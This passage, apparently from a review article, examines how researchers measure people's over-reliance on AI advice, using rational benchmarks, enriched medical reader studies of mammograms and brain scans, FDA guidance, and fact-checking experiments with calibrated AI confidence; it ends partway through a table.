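Changes in how often people consult the AI could affect the average much more. In the group without a time limit in Shaw and Nave's Study 2, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 80.0% of problems when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. The group as a whole solved 46.9% without AI. If that baseline also holds for the frequent users, they gained 33 points from right advice and lost 27 from wrong advice. Their break-even accuracy would be 44%, higher than in Study 1, but at 95% accuracy they would gain 30 points instead of 23. Frequent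 use increases both the benefit and the harm, but the benefit grows more when the AI is accurate. These people chose to consult the chatbot often, though, so others might not do as well if persuaded to use it more.

At the other extreme, people who discovered that a chatbot was only 5% accurate would presumably stop using it, so its net effect would shrink towards zero. The projected 12-point loss applies to people who do not discover the chatbot's low accuracy.

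### What a rational user would do

People could reach an over-reliance rate of zero only if they knew every time the AI was wrong. It is fairer to compare them with a rational benchmark, which is the best result a person could achieve with the information they have.

Suppose a person is right on 70% of two-option questions, an AI is right on 85%, and their errors are independent. Only the AI is right on 0.85 × 0.30, or 25.5%, of the questions, and only the person is right on 0.15 × 0.70, or 10.5%. They therefore disagree on 36% of the questions, and the AI is right in 71% of those disagreements. With no other clue about who is right, the person should side with the AI every time, which would give them an accuracy of 85% and an over-reliance rate of 100%. If they rejected the AI's answer in a random half of the disagreements, their over-reliance rate would fall to 65%, but their accuracy would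 fall to 77.5%.

The 71% figure depends on the AI's and the person's errors being independent, but the advice to side with the AI does not. The share of questions that only the AI gets right, minus the share that only the person gets right, always equals the AI's accuracy minus the person's. On two-option questions, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so whichever is more accurate overall is right in most disagreements.

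People usually have further clues, such as how sure they feel. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) proves that people who know their own chance of being right on each question should follow the AI whenever that chance is below the AI's accuracy. As they rely on the AI more, their accuracy rises until they reach that threshold, then falls as they replace their own answers with ones less likely to be right.

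For example, the person who is right 70% of the time might be 90% accurate on half of the questions and guessing on the rest. They should trust themselves on the first half and the 85% accurate AI on the second, which would make them 87.5% accurate, better than either alone. Their over-reliance rate would still be 55%, because they would accept all the AI's errors on the second half and sometimes make the same mistake themselves on the first.

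#### Shared evidence

People can misuse advice even when they know how accurate the AI is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) divides the benefit of AI help into the value of what the AI adds to the person's own information and a penalty for using that help badly. The help does harm when the penalty is larger than the value.

The misuse under study is correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know. For example, a doctor worried by a test result may count that result twice by becoming more worried when an AI agrees, not realising that the AI based its answer on the same test.

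In one mathematical model, the harm from AI help depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse, so it is better to withhold it until it improves. With high overlap, it is never best for the AI to help the person; the person should decide alone while the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone once it is strong. There is therefore no universal break-even accuracy, and two equally accurate AIs could have opposite net effects if one repeats what the person knows and the other adds something new.

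### Relying too much and relying at the wrong times

Guo and colleagues use a rational benchmark to distinguish poor results caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from those caused by following it on the wrong items. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person's final answer matches the AI's, so participants have to give an initial answer before they see the advice.

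Their method compares participants with three scores:

- The baseline is the better of two simple strategies, always keeping one's own answer or always taking the AI's.
- The benchmark is the score of a rational user who picks whichever answer is more likely to be right on each item, given everything on the screen.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score a rational user could get while siding with the AI exactly as often as the participant did.

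The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the participant's actual score is discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong items. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark so that they can compare experiments.

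The table applies this to the person who is 90% accurate on half of the questions and guesses on the rest, with an 85% accurate AI. The baseline is 85% and the benchmark is 87.5%. The losses are in percentage points, before the division.

| Strategy | Sides with AI in disagreements | Over-reliance rate | Accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI only when guessing | 69% | 55% | 87.5% | 0 | 0 |
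| Always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 85.0% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Follows the AI in a random 69% of disagreements | 69% | 79% | 80.4% | 0 | 7.1 |

Someone who follows the AI in the right number of disagreements, but chooses which ones at random, makes more mistakes than someone who always follows it, despite having a lower over-reliance rate.

#### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, in which the AI was much more accurate than people. In every condition they examined, participants would have done better by always following the AI. Even a rational user would have gained very little from considering the human answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together than the AI alone. Telling participants the AI's accuracy worked better than highlighting words in the review, with smaller discrimination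 loss and similar reliance loss.

Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not help further, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis agrees that participants followed the AI too often, but finds that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would not have addressed the main problem.

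In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some people answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and others saw it from the start. The original analysis showed no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that answering first brought people closer to the right amount of reliance on the AI, but made them slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it.

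These findings depend on how Guo and colleagues estimated the benchmark. When every item is different, as with hotel reviews, the data cannot show how often the AI is right on items exactly like a given one. Their main analysis assumes the rational user knew the results in the data in advance, which sets the benchmark too high and can exaggerate discrimination loss. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar items, which gives a lower benchmark, and report that their conclusions held.

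Their method also requires the final answer to be either the person's or the AI's, so it does not suit numerical estimates, where people often settle on something in between. It cannot show whether people chose badly because they misjudged the AI or themselves. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) extends the approach by measuring how much useful information the human decisions contain that the AI decisions do not use, and vice versa.

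#### A version without unaided answers

Schoeffer and colleagues separate the amount of reliance from its quality in experiments where people never answer alone. They measure the amount by overall agreement, *A*. On two-option questions, AI accuracy and agreement together limit what final accuracy can be. Their three cases reduce to one line:

|*a* + *A* − 1| ≤ final accuracy ≤ 1 − |*a* − *A*|

With a 90% accurate AI, someone who agrees with it less than 80% of the time will do worse than the AI alone, however well they choose when to disagree. The quality of reliance, *Q*, measures where the person's accuracy falls within the possible range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

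The *Q* that a person would get by chance depends on the AI's accuracy, so Schoeffer and colleagues are not quite right that *Q* is independent of accuracy and therefore allows comparisons between studies. If people cannot tell right advice from wrong and agree with the AI more often than it is right, their expected *Q* equals the AI's error rate, which is 0.30 with a 70% accurate AI and 0.10 with a 90% accurate one. A *Q* of 0.25 would therefore be worse than chance in one study and better in the other.

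Their framework explains why some changes to the way an AI presents advice appear to work. If people accept right and wrong advice equally often, raising their agreement by ten percentage points changes their accuracy by 10(2*a* − 1) points, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. Their accuracy rises by nine points if the AI is 95% accurate, stays the same if it is 50% accurate and falls by five points if it is 25% accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the AI was right on 75% of trials, more frequent agreement raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% with plain advice to 66.9% with two added features. The same features could have looked useless or harmful in an experiment with a less accurate AI.

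A participant can also outperform the AI by luck, which can be mistaken for good judgment. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong, and who agrees with a 70% accurate AI on seven items out of ten, has an 18% chance of doing better than the AI.

### What participants need to know

A benchmark is fair only if participants could in principle have reached it. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025), the later version of their paper on this standard, Hullman, Kale and Hartline say that researchers must tell participants the possible answers, how each answer will be scored, and enough about the cases and the AI to work out how likely each outcome is.

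One example is an experiment in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. Under one scoring rule, a participant who books gains 50 cents if the flight leaves on time and loses $1 if it is late. A participant who doesn't book loses 50 cents if the flight leaves on time and gains 80 cents if it is late. Suppose the AI predicts that a flight will be on time, with a 60% chance of being right. Booking then loses 10 cents on average, while not booking gains 2 cents. The participant should therefore reject the AI's advice even though it is probably right, and a researcher who counted this as under-reliance would be criticising the better choice.

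Only seven of the 39 studies examined gave participants enough information to choose an answer in every condition. In 25, the researchers paid participants by one rule and judged them by another. In some cases, the information was sufficient but inaccurate, most often because the researchers told participants how accurate the AI had been on test data and then showed them items on which its accuracy was different.

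If participants have the necessary information, Hullman and colleagues can trace a poor decision to one of four causes, each of which needs a different remedy. Participants may start with wrong beliefs about how common each outcome is, misread the display, fail to adjust their beliefs correctly, or choose badly given what they believe.

#### Objections to rational benchmarks

Hullman and colleagues argue that withholding information from participants does not make an experiment realistic. Some researchers do this on purpose because people at work seldom have a full description of their task. But people at work have their own goals and experience, while participants with vague instructions have to guess what the researchers want. Their guesses will differ, and there is no reason to expect the resulting mix of behaviour to resemble behaviour at work.

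Another objection is that nobody reasons like an ideal statistician. Hullman and colleagues agree, but they use the ideal as a standard for measuring mistakes, not as a prediction of how people reason. Critics also worry that a fixed scoring rule hides real differences in what people value. Hullman and colleagues answer that researchers can study those differences, but should not then call anyone's decision flawed.

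Some tasks are harder to score because they have no clear right answer. In a comment on Jessica Hullman's blog post about the paper, a researcher who studies sudden deterioration in hospital patients pointed out that staff can do anything from hanging a bag of fluids to calling an emergency team. If the treatment works, the predicted crisis never happens, and nobody can tell whether the prediction was right. Rational benchmarks and over-reliance rates are not much use in such cases.

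Rational benchmarks also conflict with a definition of appropriate reliance quoted by Raees and Papangelis, which is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who always follows an AI that is more accurate than they are doesn't show this ability, even if this is their best strategy. An organisation that employs them to catch the AI's errors would need to give them better information or stop counting on them as a safeguard.

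Finally, a benchmark calculated from an experiment applies only to the items in that experiment. If researchers set the AI's accuracy at 50% and tell participants so, a rational participant will be warier than they should be with a 95% accurate AI at work. Telling participants the accuracy makes it fair to judge their decisions, but it also makes their behaviour a worse guide to ordinary use. Researchers don't need a rational benchmark to measure the net effect of AI access. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised comparison can show whether access raised or lowered accuracy, even if participants knew too little for their choices to be called biased.

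## Medical reader studies with more disease and more AI errors than practice

In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of past cases, such as mammograms or brain scans, for which the researchers know the right answer. They usually read the cases with AI and, as a baseline, without it. Researchers report sensitivity, the share of cases with disease that readers flag, and specificity, the share of healthy cases they clear.

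Reader studies seldom use a natural sample of cases. Disease is often far more common in the study set than in the clinic, and in some studies AI errors are too. The results still seem closer to practice than those of experiments with trivia or puzzles, because reader studies use real clinicians and often real AI products.

### Why researchers enrich the set

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, used the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had breast cancer. They put the prevalence of cancer in ordinary screening at 0.6%. At that rate, an unselected sample would have needed about 14,000 women to include 85 with cancer, and each of the four second readers would have had to read every examination.

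Cancers that an AI misses are rarer still. An AI that finds 85% of cancers misses about one for every 1,000 women screened, so researchers would need about 22,000 women to see how readers respond to 20 such misses.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical software before companies may sell it, accepts this reasoning. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for companies whose software looks for abnormalities in scans, notes that a trial in real clinical conditions may need too many patients when a disease is very rare. The guidance allows companies to use an enriched set of past cases instead.

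### Adding disease and adding AI errors

When researchers add cancers to a study set, they can pick the cancers at random from all cancers and the healthy women at random from all healthy women. The AI then misses the same share of cancers as in practice and raises false alarms about the same share of healthy women. Researchers change those shares if they instead pick cases because the AI got them wrong, or if they invent wrong AI advice.

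For example, a hypothetical AI finds 85% of cancers and clears 80% of healthy women. The table shows its results on three sets of 1,000 women.

| Set | AI accuracy | Cancers missed | False alarms | Share of AI flags that are cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening, 0.6% with cancer | 80% | 1 | 199 | 2.5% |
| Half with cancer, AI errors as they fall | 82.5% | 75 | 100 | 81% |
| Half with cancer, half of the advice wrong | 50% | 250 | 250 | 50% |

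Adding cancer cases hardly changes this AI's accuracy, but it makes a flag much more likely to be correct. In ordinary screening, 39 flags in 40 are false alarms, while in the study set, where half the cases are cancers, four flags in five are correct. A reader who notices this should take flags much more seriously in the study than at work. Nearly all the wrong advice in ordinary screening is false alarms, but 43% of it in the study set is missed cancers. An over-reliance rate that pools both kinds of error and is measured on one set therefore does not apply to the other, even if readers treat each kind exactly as before.

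### Mammograms with invented advice

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of how far wrong advice misleads doctors. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

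| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. These drops in accuracy are measured against readings with correct suggestions, not against readings without AI, so some of the gap may come from correct suggestions improving on what radiologists would have done alone. A wrong category also does not always mean a missed cancer, because the scale has several grades.

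Sánchez gives three reasons not to apply the figures to clinical practice: the AI was simulated, its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of clinical systems, and the readings had no consequences for patients. But the high error rate does not show that radiologists would accept a smaller share of wrong suggestions at work, because they might accept a larger share from an AI that was usually right.

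The first ten suggestions were all correct, which also gave the radiologists good reason to think the AI was better than it was. An AI that is right 70% of the time has less than a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right. In that respect the experiment may resemble work with a good product, which users come to trust before it fails. But the failures then came much faster than they would with a good product.

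An eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes does have an unaided baseline. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations, a set enriched with AI errors, both with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The 32-point drop directly measures how much the AI's failure to flag a cancer reduced readers' detection, though the study had few readers and examinations.

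Researchers have begun to enrich tests of chatbots in the same way. In another trial in the review, 44 physicians worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. One group received suggestions that contained serious errors in three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately, although every physician had completed 20 hours of AI training. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

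### False alarms on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used errors made by a real product. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 scans from a practice that routinely used the AI. On ten scans, the AI had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel. On the other ten, it had correctly marked an aneurysm and made no false marks. Each radiologist read every scan once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart.

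The false alarms mostly affected inexperienced readers. Without AI, the three of them were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of their 30 judgments about the falsely marked places, but in only seven with AI. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan nine times without AI and 21 times with it. Moderately experienced readers were certain 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Very experienced readers were certain 19 times either way.

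The inexperienced readers found 69% of aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it. However, Kim and colleagues did not test how readers respond when the AI misses an aneurysm, so the experiment shows the benefit of correct marks but not the harm from missing ones.

Researchers also can't reweight the results to match practice, because every scan in the set had at least one AI mark. The set therefore left out the most common kind of case, a healthy scan that the AI leaves unmarked. Kim and colleagues estimate that 2% of people have an aneurysm, and cite research in which such systems found 91.2% of aneurysms and had a specificity of 83.5%. With those figures, about 82% of scans in practice would be healthy and unmarked, and the study has no data on how AI affects readers of those scans.

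By the same figures, about 162 scans in 1,000 would have a false alarm, and only about one mark in ten would be a real aneurysm. (The correct figure is 10.1%. The paper gives 11.3%, apparently because it divides true marks by false marks instead of by all marks.) If inexperienced readers reacted to these false alarms as they did to those in the study, they would recommend about 65 extra MRI scans per 1,000 patients. That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers found their false alarms by searching radiologists' reports, which are more likely to mention a convincing false alarm than an absurd one.

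Readers' comments suggest the opposite error among experienced radiologists. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI's mark even if they doubted there was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences. A study without patients or lawsuits cannot measure this kind of over-reliance.

### Do readers behave differently when disease is rare?

Reweighting corrects for the mix of cases only if readers treat each kind of case the same way in the study and in practice. Radiologists have long doubted that they do. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Clinical Impact of 939 Chest Radiographs* summarises an argument by Kundel, who considered a test with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. With such a test, 83% of positive results are correct if 5% of people have the disease, but only 4.5% are correct if 0.05% have it. Kundel suggested that readers who see little disease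 may unconsciously become more reluctant to flag anything, which would lead them to raise fewer false alarms but also miss more disease.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this with radiologists at a screening service where about 1% of women had cancer. They added 100 test cases, one at a time, to the ordinary workload. Fourteen radiologists read them without knowing which cases were tests. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 in a laratory, where half of the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers in ordinary work than in the laboratory. But those in the laboratory also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them, so the higher share of cancers may not explain the whole difference.

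#### The same mammograms at two prevalences

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, added AI to a similar comparison. They took 758 mammograms from Swedish screening, half of them from women who developed cancer within two years, and looked up what the original radiologists had decided. Three other radiologists, who were not told how many of the women had cancer, then read the whole set in pairs and discussed any case that either had flagged. They read it first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with AI.

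The last column of the table reweights each result to a prevalence of 0.6%.

| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recalls per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 19 |
| Enriched set, without AI | 81% | 67% | 330 |
| Enriched set, with AI | 75% | 86% | 143 |

No screening programme could call back a third of all women for further tests. The study radiologists flagged healthy women about 20 times as often as the radiologists who first read the same mammograms. Reweighting doesn't remove this difference because it only corrects for the proportion of healthy women in the set.

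Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common and became more willing to flag it. This is plausible, but prevalence may not explain the whole difference. The study radiologists were not the ones who made the original decisions. They lacked the biopsy histories and reported symptoms that the original radiologists could see, and they knew their decisions would not affect anyone.

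The study radiologists recalled 39 women with cancer only when reading without AI and 16 other women with cancer only when reading with it, a net loss of 23 with AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two ways in which AI can mislead readers. It can shift their balance of missed cancers and false alarms towards its own, so that one kind of mistake falls as the other rises, or it can lead them to repeat its mistakes of any kind. The researchers see possible benefits in the shift, such as more consistent decisions between radiologists, but none in repeated mistakes.

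They also misreport the error rates of Dratsch and colleagues when comparing those results with their own. They write that readers wrongly followed the AI in 20 to 45% of cases, but those are the shares of mammograms that readers rated correctly despite wrong advice, so the error rates were 55 to 80%.

#### Rare cancers and untrained readers

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, studied computer advice at a lower prevalence of cancer but did not compare it with a higher one. They ran four experiments with 39, 39, 38 and 36 people from a university's participant panel, who had no medical expertise but had practised spotting cancers. Each person judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer the researchers had pasted in. The computer's advice was right on two-thirds of the cancers and two-thirds of the healthy images.

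The experiments differed in the wording of the advice ("Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely") and in whether a message appeared on every image or only on suspicious ones. Across all four experiments, people missed more cancers when the computer failed to flag them and raised more false alarms when it flagged a healthy image. The gap in missed cancers was larger when every image had a message, perhaps because an explicit "Cancer Absent" discouraged people from looking. People missed the fewest cancers overall when "Cancer Present" appeared only on suspicious images.

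In one experiment, where "Cancer Likely" appeared only on suspicious images, people instead missed more of the cancers that the computer had flagged than of those it had not. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this, and the same wording did not have that effect when every image had a message.

They call the difference between flagged and unflagged images over-reliance, but their measure would also count sensible use of the advice. In their set, 18% of flagged images contained a cancer, compared with 5% of unflagged ones. Anyone who took this into account would look harder at flagged images and make more false alarms on them. The experiments had no group that worked without advice, so they cannot show how much worse wrong advice made people's performance. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) summarises related research in which computer aids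 helped people find rare cancers when accurate but increased missed cancers when inaccurate.

Patterson and Kunar acknowledge that their 10% prevalence is still far higher than in screening. People search less thoroughly when targets are rarer, which suggests that enriched studies may underestimate how often readers miss a cancer that the AI has also missed, and overestimate how often they accept a false alarm. This remains a prediction, because none of these studies randomly assigned readers to different prevalences with and without AI.

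### A double-reading study that reweighted its results

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. Sossavi and colleagues tested what happens when an AI replaces the first reader. Five radiologists and a commercial AI each marked suspicious areas on the 220 women's mammograms. Four other radiologists, acting as second readers, then reviewed the marks and could accept, dismiss or add to them. For each case and each second reader, the researchers randomly assigned whether the marks came from the AI or a person, and whether the second reader knew which.

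Final decisions were correct for 80.8% of breasts when the AI went first and 85.0% when a person did. Sensitivity was 85.2% with the AI first and 90.7% with a person first, and specificity was 79.5% and 83.6%. Reweighted to a prevalence of 0.6%, the results imply 208 recalls per 1,000 screens with the AI first and 168 with a person first. Both are around ten times the rate in a large Swedish screening trial, which recalled about 2% of women. As in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, reweighting did not bring readers' decisions close to those in practice. Readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, which probably contributed to the gap.

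The researchers also asked whether second readers treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. With the correctness of the first reading held equal, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had gone first. Second readers made more corrections when they knew who had gone first (19.1% compared with 13.6%). These percentages seem to be shares of all cases read, so they would change with the number of errors in the set even if second readers caught the same share of them. They cannot be shares of first-reader errors, because the published counts show that second readers corrected 213 of 446, or 48%.

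Second readers also dismissed cancers 13 times after the AI had correctly marked them, but never after a person had. In six of these cases, they did not know that the marks came from the AI, so prejudice against AI does not fully explain the dismissals. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the lesions were subtle, that frequent false alarms had worn readers down, or that the AI's boxes were the wrong size to draw attention.

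### When a randomised comparison carries over

Sossavi and colleagues accept that enrichment may have made their readers more vigilant, so they advise against using their correction rates as estimates for screening programmes. They treat their behavioural findings as relative effects, and argue that these comparisons remain valid because both arms used the same enriched cases and the order was randomised.

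Enrichment therefore did not create the difference between the arms, and putting this AI first did lower accuracy in this set. But, as with any selected items, the effect may differ in size or even direction in ordinary screening if it depends on something that enrichment changed.

The Swedish study shows how the AI's effect could reverse between an enriched set and ordinary screening. The AI alone flagged 69% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women, because its threshold had been set to match radiologists in ordinary screening. In the enriched set, readers without AI flagged far more than the AI did, so the AI made them less willing to flag and they found fewer cancers. The original radiologists had found only 61% of the cancers, so if AI pulls readers towards its own threshold, it would have led them to find more. In the large Swedish trial of routine screening, which used a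 different AI, AI support raised sensitivity without lowering specificity.

Enrichment also makes an AI flag more likely to be correct, and so more deserving of attention. In the double-reading study, nearly half of the breasts that the AI flagged had cancer, but at a prevalence of 0.6%, fewer than 2% would. Second readers dismissed 13 correct marks in the study, and they might dismiss a larger share of correct marks after months in which almost every mark was false.

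Even if an effect carries over to ordinary screening, "relative" can mean several things, including a difference or a ratio between rates. On healthy breasts, the false-alarm rate in the double-reading study was 16.4% with a person first and 20.5% with the AI first. If the person-first rate in ordinary screening were 1.5%, putting the AI first would add 41 false alarms per 1,000 healthy cases if the difference of 4.1 percentage points carried over, but only about four if the ratio did. The experiment cannot show which is right, because it measured the effect at only one level of vigilance.

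Second readers' doubled odds of correcting an AI may also reflect errors that were easier to spot, rather than a more critical attitude to AI. The researchers randomised whether the AI or a person read first, but not which cases each got wrong. Second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. If human first readers seldom marked calcium deposits of this kind, their remaining errors would have been harder to catch. Comparing readings with and without knowledge of the first reader's identity is cleaner, because the researchers randomised that knowledge directly.

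A relative result is most likely to hold in practice when researchers randomise what they are comparing, report cancers and healthy cases separately, and find a similar effect at different prevalences and error rates. Comparing two displays of the same AI's advice is usually safer than comparing AI with no AI, because enrichment affects readers' trust in the advice in both groups. But which display works better can still depend on how often the AI is wrong.

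### What US guidance recommends

The FDA's 2022 guidance describes a retrospective study with a higher proportion of disease cases than in practice as a possible substitute for a trial in the clinic. The guidance covers software that points out possible abnormalities, not software that diagnoses or triages patients. The FDA still lists it as final, although it is not legally binding.

The FDA lets companies enrich a study with more disease than readers would see in practice, but tells them to weigh the amount of enrichment against the bias it may introduce. In what the FDA calls context bias, readers who realise that disease is unusually common may change how they read, which can distort sensitivity and specificity. The share of flags that are correct in any enriched set won't match the share in practice, so companies have to recalculate it using a prevalence from another source. The FDA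 also warns that readers may behave differently when they know that their readings won't affect any patient's care.

The guidance separately allows companies to run a "stress test" with more hard cases than a clinic would see, such as extra scans with small polyps, as long as the cases fall within the product's intended use. The FDA encourages such tests because they need fewer cases and show how the software performs in important groups of patients. It also notes that they can exaggerate the software's benefit if the software helps most with hard cases.

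However, the agency recommends against choosing cases by how the software performed on them, because selecting its successes or failures could make it look more or less useful than it is. A study built like the aneurysm experiment, with its ten chosen false alarms, would not follow this guidance. The guidance is reasonable for testing whether a product helps doctors overall, but studies that follow it provide little evidence about what doctors do when the product fails. For example, such a study with 85 cancers and an AI that finds 85% of them would include only about 13 missed cancers.

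The AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let some manufacturers of radiology AI skip the agency's review before sale. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), Harrison.ai pointed out that the FDA commonly recommends studies in which several readers interpret many cases, although the regulations do not explicitly require them. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA rejected the petition on April 1, 2026. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists looking at the images would readily notice product changes that affected safety. The FDA replied that a doctor often cannot tell whether the AI is right about a suspicious screening mammogram until the patient has had a biopsy.

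## Natural case samples and records of AI in use

To learn how people handle the usual mix of cases, which enriched reader studies do not show, researchers can draw cases at random and keep the AI's actual answers, run a trial in routine work, or study records of AI assistants in use. The closer a study is to everyday use, the harder it is to tell whether a piece of advice was wrong, and so whether people should have rejected it.

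### Fact-checking at every level of AI confidence

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked members of the US public to judge whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o. The statements came from FEVEROUS, a research database of claims that one set of annotators wrote from Wikipedia pages and another set labelled. The researchers discarded unclear and ungrammatical statements, which left 41,969, of which 65.4% were true. They gave each of the 1,501 participants 30 of these, chosen at random.

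Participants saw each statement with the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates against the labels, so about 70% of the statements with an estimate of 70% were true. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer and learned the truth after each statement.

Because the AI is calibrated, someone who always picks the answer it rates as more likely will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger, when its estimate is *x*. The researchers measured how often people were right at each value of *x* and called this *V*(*x*). When the AI's estimate was 50%, people got 62% right. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. Overall they scored 73.5%, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, because their gains on statements with estimates near 50% offset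 their losses on those with more extreme estimates.

Under-reliance was therefore the mistake that hurt accuracy in this experiment. Moehring said in an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025) that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it put the chance that a statement was true at 95%. They seem to have under-relied mainly because they overrated their own information. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's undue distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. People relied on the AI far more for the film questions, where they copied nearly everything, but here the AI gave only a percentage instead of a fluent answer, and participants got feedback.

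#### Predicting how other designs would perform

The researchers wanted to predict how well people would do under untested arrangements. If the AI gives the estimate *x* on a share *f*(*x*) of cases, and people's accuracy on those cases is *V*(*x*), their overall accuracy is the sum of *f*(*x*) × *V*(*x*) over all values of *x*. A new arrangement changes *f* but not *V*. This is reweighting with cases grouped by the AI's stated confidence, which is known at the time, instead of by whether its advice was right.

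The method assumes that a person's chance of answering correctly depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording or the spread of estimates behind that probability. For example, it assumes that people do equally well with a 70% that the AI gave directly and a 70% that is the average of two groups of statements, at 50% and 90%.

A second experiment with 2,000 people tested the predictions.

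| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide, without the AI's estimates | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide, with the AI's estimates | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide, with estimates reduced to three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without estimates | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with estimates | 75.1% | 74.9% |

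The largest prediction error, 1.6 points, occurred when people had no estimates. They probably did better than predicted because the statements on which the AI is confident are also somewhat easier for people, which slightly violates the assumption.

The assumption could fail badly where the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. Moehring told Krass about another experiment, in which more than 225 radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI that outperformed about three-quarters of them. On average, access to the AI did not change their accuracy. It helped when the AI was confident and hurt when the AI was uncertain, apparently because the radiologists counted the same evidence twice, an error called correlation neglect.

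In a 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues also predict that people who saw estimates from a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, would score 83.0%. That is worse than the model alone, which agreed with the labels on 86.4% of a random 5,000 statements. The prediction assumes that people would respond to an estimate of 95% in the same way even if the AI gave such estimates much more often.

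#### When the labels are wrong

The researchers checked 20 statements on which the newer model disagreed with the label and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Such labels affect overall accuracy modestly but can change the over-reliance rate a lot. As a model improves, its real errors become rarer and mislabelled items make up more of its apparent errors. If the 20 statements are typical, most of the "errors" that people accepted from this model would be correct or debatable answers.

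The researchers drew statements at random from claims that annotators wrote for a dataset, so the results may not apply to the claims that professional fact-checkers encounter.

### AI built for a study and AI that exists outside it

GPT-4o existed before the fact-checking experiment and had many other uses. *A taxonomy of AI experiments* (Alekseev and Strobel, 2026) classifies experiments mainly by whether the AI was built exclusively for research. It first separates out experiments in which the AI is only a label, with no working system behind it. It then divides experiments using systems that were not built exclusively for research by whether people used the AI in a controlled environment or where they would normally use it.

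In one example, a company introduced an AI assistant among more than 5,000 customer-support workers. The assistant suggested replies during real conversations, and workers with access to it resolved 15% more issues per hour. Only the last type in the table includes experiments like this one.

| Type | The AI | Setting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
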